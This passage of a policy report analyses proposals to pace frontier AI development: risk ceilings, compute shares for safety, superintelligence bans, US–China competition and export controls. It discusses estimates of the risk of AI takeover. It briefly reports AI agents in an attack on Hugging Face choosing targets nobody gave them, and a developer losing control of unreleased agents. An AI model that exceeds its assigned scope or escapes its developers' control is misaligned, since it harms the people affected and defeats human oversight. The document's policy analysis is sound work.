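| Pause with safety research | 12 months, starting early | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Minimum shares | 25% for safety, 7.7% left for capability research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Only older models | 21 months old | From a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |
| Risk ceiling | About 1.6% per company per month | From a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |

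The risk ceiling has both the best and the worst result. Like the rule on older models, it slows developers mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when the models already in use are most dangerous and each extra month adds to the risk. The AI Futures Project wants the extra time at that point because more capable AI could help with safety research. In Gan's model, slowing down late works if safety research becomes more productive as models or computing power improve, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period. Otherwise, moving computing power into safety research early is more reliable.

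### From 40 per cent to 1 per cent a month

The AI Futures Project derives its monthly ceiling from a total risk of 40 per cent shared by three companies, but it does not give the number of months. If the takeoff period lasts 18 months, the three companies run the monthly risk 54 times in total. A risk of 0.94 per cent each time, or about 1 per cent, produces the 40 per cent total, because the chance that nothing happens is 0.9906^54, or about 60 per cent.

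But takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the ceiling is meant to slow it down. If the ceiling added a year, the companies would together run the monthly risk 90 times over 30 months, and each could average a risk of only 0.57 per cent a month. At 1 per cent a month, the total risk would be almost 60 per cent.

The sum also depends on the number of companies. With five companies and 18 months, the average would again have to be 0.57 per cent. A fixed ceiling for each company would therefore let the total risk rise whenever a new developer reached the frontier.

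The AI Futures Project notes, in a footnote to the 1 per cent figure, that it is also hard to decide when an AI takeover has happened. A definition such as a billion deaths might be met only after governments had lost the power to respond. An earlier threshold, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on. Assessors who used different definitions would produce different percentages for the same company.

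The figures of 18 months, 75 per cent and 40 per cent are judgments, which the group offers as an example. Its estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped is also a judgment, and the group uses it to decide how much delay the United States can accept.

The group also expects less danger early in takeoff, so it would set the ceiling for any one month above the average. The ceiling alone is therefore a weak guarantee. Gan's ceiling of 1.6 per cent a month per company would allow a total risk of 77 per cent if three companies stayed at it for 30 months. The modelled totals are much lower because the companies spend most of that time well below the ceiling.

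### A ceiling can conflict with a deadline

A government that wants to stay ahead of a foreign rival has to limit delay as well as danger. Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on danger and a maximum delay of 12 months. The answer depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the developer did no safety research. The developer therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. If all its computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, but the developer also needs some of its computing power to build the model. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could ensure that the developer met both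 the ceiling and the deadline.

One plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The developer spends the first year on safety research alone. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even at 69 per cent of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. If productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent of what was assumed, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

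The result helps a government choose between fixing shares of computing power and setting a ceiling. With fixed shares, officials know roughly when stronger models will arrive but not how dangerous they will be, whereas a ceiling limits the danger but not the delay. Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12 if safety research were half as productive as expected, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

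*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a more general case for limits that change with the evidence. In its model, a company may know more than the government about a technology's dangers, but it cares less about the harm or gains more from success than society does. People learn about the dangers both by expanding the technology and by waiting, but they can't reverse an expansion. The government caps how far the technology can advance by each date and revises the cap as it learns.

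Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns. If a company goes slower than the cap, it is keeping its options open in case of bad news, and that caution also benefits the public. The government therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast. The proof supports adjusting a limit as tests improve, but it covers a single company whose progress officials can observe and leaves out the race between companies.

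### Bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligence altogether. Sanders announced the plan on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles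 Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

A ban on superintelligence must define the term, and the bill's sponsors have used two definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the release for the bill's introduction as republished by the Orlando Advocate, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The first definition might ban models that companies already sell, while the second would let developers get much closer to the danger before the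 ban applied.

The legal analysis *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that the law cannot easily define in computational terms what makes a system like a human mind, and that a ban may drive the work underground or abroad. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would avoid the problem of definition by banning activities that bring superintelligence closer, such as large training runs, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

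Sanders had tried another approach in March. His bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would halt construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. This would limit the supply of computing power. In Gan's equations, freezing a developer's computing power at the start of the takeoff period would lengthen that period from 18 to about 32 months, even if the developer still used half of its computing power for capability research. A construction moratorium would slow developers less than a freeze, because they could put better chips into existing buildings or rent computers abroad. It would also affect data centres that have little to do with frontier AI.

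### Lost benefits and less capable tools

Slower progress means people wait longer for better AI. Under Gan's plan with a full year of safety research, customers would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. Under a milder version with seven and a half months of safety research, they would lose 4.1 per cent over five years and about half over the first two, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. These figures cover only the value of AI services to customers, so they exclude harms such as the deaths of patients waiting for a drug that a more capable model would have helped to find.

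The AI Futures Project's proposals would reduce the drawbacks of a limit in different ways. Minimum shares would let developers keep earning money from existing models, and customers might get more computing power than before. A risk ceiling would let a developer advance quickly if it could show that doing so was safe.

Another objection is that researchers need capable models to study the problems that capable models cause. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a pause that comes too early would waste time, because researchers would have to work with poor tools.

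Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves computers from capability research to safety research. If early discoveries still work on later models, pausing at once is best, even if safety research would become three times as productive by the end. Waiting is noticeably better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. In that case, the best time to pause is after about nine months, which gives a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. The objection can therefore change the best date, but the case for a pause still holds in this model.

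### Who could impose a limit, and could they abuse it?

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing now "with essentially no further preparation", although it accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A reader of the project's website objected that no existing law mentions shares of computing power or limits on capability. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industrial resources, but Congress designed it to increase production, and a court might reject its use to limit what data centres do.

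The reader estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and they are confident that aggressive pacing would be good at that point. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The government's export order against Anthropic in June also shows that officials may act before a new law passes, using one written for something else. But even if the government acted quickly in an emergency, it would still need trained inspectors. METR's access at Anthropic has been voluntary, as a third reader pointed out, so a company could withdraw such access just when an audit threatened its training plans.

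Some readers feared the government more than the companies. One expected officials to use an emergency to gain power and to violate constitutional rights. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic makes it easy to imagine an official using a risk ceiling to punish a company.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the ceiling is the proposal most open to abuse. A government could pressure the assessors, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. A rule on shares of computing power would apply equally to every developer, and an outsider could more easily show that a favoured company had broken it. Minimum shares are therefore safer under a government that people distrust, even if a well-run ceiling would work better.

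### Disputed forecasts

Honest assessors could also disagree widely about the risk. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 per cent in 2022, according to Gan, and surveys of AI researchers give lower figures for extremely bad outcomes. If a full-speed takeoff by three companies over 18 months carried a 10 per cent risk, each company would account for an average of only about 0.2 per cent a month. A ceiling of 1 per cent would then slow no company until near the end of that period, if at all. The government could lower the ceiling, but would have to decide which estimate to believe. Officials could set minimum shares without a monthly estimate, although they would still need some view of the danger to justify the cost.

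Other critics doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. One reader saw little direct evidence that AI systems can keep improving themselves at the pace the AI Futures Project expects, and thought that shortages of data, chips and energy could slow progress anyway. The group replies that if progress is slow, its rule on older models would do little harm, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as useful as a new one. This reply does not work for minimum shares, which would restrict capability research whether or not AI was about to speed up its own development.

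Some members of the AI Futures Project think starting aggressive pacing now would clearly be good, while others consider it neutral or only slightly good. They all support trials, particularly of a safety share between 5 and 20 per cent, because officials and companies would learn how to enforce one before they needed it.

### No limit, or a complete halt

Some readers rejected any limit. One wanted unrestricted development, lower barriers for new companies, and liability for users instead of developers. This would help competition, but it doesn't deal with the danger the proposals address. In the attack on Hugging Face, the developer was the user, and the agents chose targets that nobody had given them.

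Other critics think pacing accepts far too much risk. The AI Futures Project's example still leaves a 40 per cent chance of takeover. The group calls a risk ceiling of 1 per cent a month "enormously high", and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a driver has to brake and not just ease off. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody can control a superintelligence, so they think approaching it more slowly only postpones the disaster.

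The AI Futures Project says it would prefer an international agreement, but that domestic rules would give officials practice in enforcing one. It expects the United States to gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, while an agreement between countries could gain several years or decades.

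## What happens if foreign developers are not bound?

Rules that make American developers test, secure and report on their models would probably shrink the United States' lead over China only a little. A long limit on the pace of development could erase the lead, which two estimates from 2026 put at between four and eight months. There is little evidence that frontier developers would move abroad to avoid safety rules. China has binding rules too, but they mainly govern what AI products may tell the public. Chinese officials and companies have so far rejected American calls to slow down.

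US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium on AI, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

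Critics of domestic limits may argue that foreign rivals will catch up while careful companies wait, that companies will move to countries with weaker rules, or that a government that has already restrained its own developers has less to offer in return for restraint abroad. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a country could lose its lead even if no company left.

### How much is a short lead worth?

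The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) at about eight. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, doubts that such a lead is worth much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down noticeably, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

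Abiri's evidence on the first condition comes partly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI.

The lead has not disappeared since then, and a country can stay eight months ahead for years if it keeps advancing. A few months could also matter much more if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress in an 18-month takeoff takes only three months, so a rival eight months behind would not be halfway when the leader finished. Abiri's argument is therefore weakest in the fast takeoff that worries many people who want to stay ahead. But developers are also most likely to lose control of a model during a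 fast takeoff, and a lead over China does not protect Americans from their own companies' accidents.

How much a rule slows companies depends on what it requires. Having to report an incident within 72 hours doesn't delay a release, but having to wait for official approval might. Abiri notes that the median US review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. This is good evidence that money and deadlines speed up reviews, but a ten-month review would still be longer than the whole American lead in AI.

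### Slower leaders leave less to copy

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. It thinks much Chinese progress comes from algorithms discovered in the United States and from *distillation*, training a model on another model's output. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*.

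In September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calling these US "allegations". IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the US lead. The companies behind such figures would benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, so the figures need independent confirmation.

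The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. This implies that Chinese developers would make four to eight months of progress in those twelve months, a third to two-thirds of their usual speed. The table shows how long the American lead would last if US law instead halved the speed of American progress.

| Chinese developers' speed | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 8 months |
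|---|---|---|
| Their usual speed | 8 months | 16 months |
| The speed implied by the AI Futures estimate | They do not catch up | 48 months |

The second row is optimistic, because American companies working at half speed would still produce new models to copy. But the table shows how much the outcome depends on copying. Someone who thinks the lead is four months and Chinese developers could keep their pace without American models has good reason to oppose halving the pace for more than eight months, unless China slows down too.

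The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. This approach is riskier when the American lead is short. With a four-month lead, most of it could already be gone if officials learned of an unreleased Chinese model three months after its completion.

Speeding up does not secure the lead either if China can steal the resulting models. IFP says developers cannot currently stop well-resourced states from taking their trained parameters. If China copied a model within weeks, both countries would have it, whatever the official lead. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks slowing capability research while rushing to improve security might leave the United States further ahead.

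This reply depends on developers using the time to improve security, so a limit on pace would need to come with a security standard. IFP cites a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for a large data centre built to resist state hackers, which a leading developer could afford. The limit would not stop distillation, because if a pause let companies keep serving customers, their rivals could keep collecting answers from existing models.

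### Would companies move abroad?

The evidence for relocation consists largely of warnings. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. The company later signed the EU's code of practice. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But considering a move is very different from making one, and the same evidence also describes shortages of talent and capital.

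Developers are more likely to keep products out of a regulated market than to relocate. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Europeans had to wait for the model, but Meta stayed in the United States.

Shipping shows that relocation can be a serious problem. More than 70 per cent of the world's merchant shipping capacity sails under the flag of a country other than the owner's, often one with lower taxes or looser rules. European governments agreed in 1982 to inspect visiting ships whatever their flag, and inspectors can detain dangerous ones. A law on AI sales can work the same way, because it still covers a developer's product if the developer moves its headquarters.

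A limit on training would be easier to escape, because a developer could run large experiments in another country and never sell the resulting model in the country that imposed the limit. The developer would still need a huge supply of chips and electricity, and the United States could refuse to export chips to a host country that lacks comparable rules.

### The White House and Utah's bill

The fear of losing to China also affects what American states may do. Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required safety plans and incident reports, as well as child protection plans for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

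Broadband Breakfast reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. It gave the broad reason that the bill went against the administration's AI agenda. Trump had set out that agenda in his December 2025 executive order, which says that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with foreign adversaries, and that 50 sets of state rules burden start-ups in particular. In the order, he also objected to state laws that reach beyond state borders or push developers to build ideological bias into their models.

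These reasons fit HB 286 poorly. A start-up earning less than $500 million would have been exempt from the heaviest duties. A company that already published a safety plan in California could have reused most of it. Reporting an incident within 15 days would not have helped a Chinese rival catch up. The White House had a stronger case against many states passing conflicting laws than against this bill. Despite White House opposition to the bill, its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5.

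### Does acting first weaken a government's hand?

If the United States slowed its developers unconditionally, China could enjoy the extra safety without giving anything in return. The United States took a similar risk in 1969, when President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up biological weapons. His decision may have helped to bring about the 1972 treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

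Domestic rules can also make a government's offer to other countries more credible. A government that cannot inspect its developers cannot show another country that they are obeying a limit. One that already has auditors inside the companies can explain how it would detect cheating, and knows what to ask for in return. This is a convincing argument for requiring inspections and records, which a government would need under any agreement. It is a weaker argument for imposing a strict limit, because showing that a government can slow its own companies does not give a rival a reason to do the same.

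One country's limit on AI risk could depend on what another country does. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening the American risk ceiling if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China accelerates. The United States could then still offer a tighter ceiling in negotiations. But officials would need reliable information about Chinese developers, and a mistaken report of acceleration could restart the race.

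### What binds Chinese developers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their products must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models on at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

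These rules have delayed products. Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment, according to a study that Abiri cites. Later reviews were often much quicker, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese companies therefore do face regulation. But Beijing dropped a broader licensing requirement from the draft, which suggests that competition has loosened the Chinese rules too.

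The Measures are much less useful against the dangers that worry Amodei. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer lost control of unreleased agents during a test, as OpenAI did in July, the Measures would probably not have required an assessment beforehand. Ordinary laws against hacking would still apply.

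China has no comprehensive AI law yet, though the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do.

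The commitments do not name a capability at which a company must stop. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI came closer in July 2025 with a framework that sets "red lines" for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so its framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### How China answered the calls for pacing

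In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, Xi opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the speech in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The phrase "just and equitable" suggests why Beijing was unlikely to welcome American plans to preserve a lead.

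Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on a global slowdown and also to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

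Beijing criticised Amodei's motives more clearly than it disputed his description of the danger. In an updated safety framework published on 14 September, a state standards body said that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and that the speed and direction of progress might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. In an editorial the same day, China Daily called for the two countries to cooperate where "neither can manage the consequences alone".

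Companies showed little interest in slowing down. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month, though that number does not show how carefully they tested the models. American companies kept releasing models too. A DeepSeek engineer said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

Chinese experts discussed narrower limits at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount" but was open to restrictions on systems that rewrite their own goals or exceed their original design limits. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident. Their proposals suggest that common rules on particular dangers could still be possible even if Beijing refuses to limit the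 overall pace of AI development.

### From national rules to shared ones

A government can bind foreign companies without a treaty by setting conditions for selling in its market. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer models there, wherever they are based, and China's generative AI Measures cover foreign services offered to its public. Market access gives the EU real influence over American companies, but it gives the United States and China less influence over each other's companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China and Americans can download Chinese open-weight models for free.

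Under *mutual recognition*, governments accept each other's checks so that companies do not have to repeat them. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of factories that make medicines. Each spent years assessing the other's inspectors and now generally relies on their reports, but still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. The AI Act allows a similar arrangement with foreign bodies that assess certain high-risk systems, but the provision does not cover general-purpose models.

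Common technical standards make recognition easier. If both countries measure hacking ability with the same tasks on the same kind of closed network, they can compare the results even if one allows a higher score than the other. They still have to keep the tasks secret, or developers could train models to pass.

### One audit, two markets

Suppose an American developer passes an outside audit of the kind Illinois requires and then wants to sell its model in the EU. The auditor has confirmed that the company followed its own safety framework. The European Commission's AI Office also needs to know whether the company has reduced systemic risks enough, so it can use only part of the audit.

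| What the AI Office needs to know | What the American audit could supply | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Records, interviews and the auditor's finding | Check that the auditor was independent |
| Can the model break into networks? | Test results, if the auditor ran tests | Repeat some of the tests |
| Could it manipulate people on a large scale? | Perhaps nothing, since American laws focus on other dangers | Run new tests |
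| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The company's own limit and reasons | Judge the limit under European rules |

If a full European evaluation took twelve weeks and the American results covered five weeks of it, recognizing those results would leave seven weeks of work. The developer would save time but would still have to meet the stricter European rules.

The AI Office would also need to guard against a lenient auditor. Suppose the audit contains 50 test results and ten are wrong. If European evaluators repeat five tests chosen at random, they have a 31 per cent chance of missing all ten errors. Repeating ten tests reduces that chance to 8 per cent. If they found an error, they could repeat the rest and stop accepting that auditor's work.

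Recognition would be harder if the developer and its auditor were Chinese. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so the AI Office might not get the original records. The office could test a copy of the model on computers in Europe, but that would not reveal how the company had trained it or what other models it was using internally. A joint team of inspectors could obtain some of this information if the Chinese government allowed it.

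### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international organisation certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would examine whether a country's laws and regulators met a common standard. Member states would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

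The United States already does something similar in aviation. In May 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. The restriction applied even to careful airlines, which gave the whole industry a reason to want a better regulator.

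For AI, certification would deal with relocation better than company audits do, because a developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose customers and possibly chips. But it is much harder to find out which AI model was used to design an imported car than to see which country an aircraft comes from. The United States and China would also have to let outsiders judge their regulators. A scheme without them could bind smaller countries while leaving out most frontier developers.

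### Chips as a lever

Export controls can slow a foreign developer that refuses common rules, and chip sales can reward one that accepts them. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy large numbers of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Future licences could also require independent safety audits.

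IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in access is only about tenfold. It attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may produce chips for disguised Chinese customers, and rented computing power. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed in Thailand. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

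IFP estimates that tighter controls could raise the advantage to more than a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Combined with action against distillation, they might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. That would make a domestic limit on the pace of AI development much less risky for the United States.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, warns in Townhall that export controls encourage rivals to build their own industry. He voted in 1998 for strict limits on satellite exports, which led foreign manufacturers to market satellites without American parts. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the law. Tiahrt points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But shipment counts are a poor measure of how powerful each chip is, and demand was growing anyway. The satellite precedent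 is also imperfect, because advanced AI chips depend on far fewer suppliers. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 with controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need.

The controls are useful in negotiations only if the United States might relax them. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers were considering adding an updated AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A permanent ban might preserve the American lead for longer, but it would give Beijing no reason to accept inspections in exchange for chips. A law that let officials license some sales to developers under verified safety rules would allow the United States to keep offering that exchange, though the American lead would be smaller if the verification failed.
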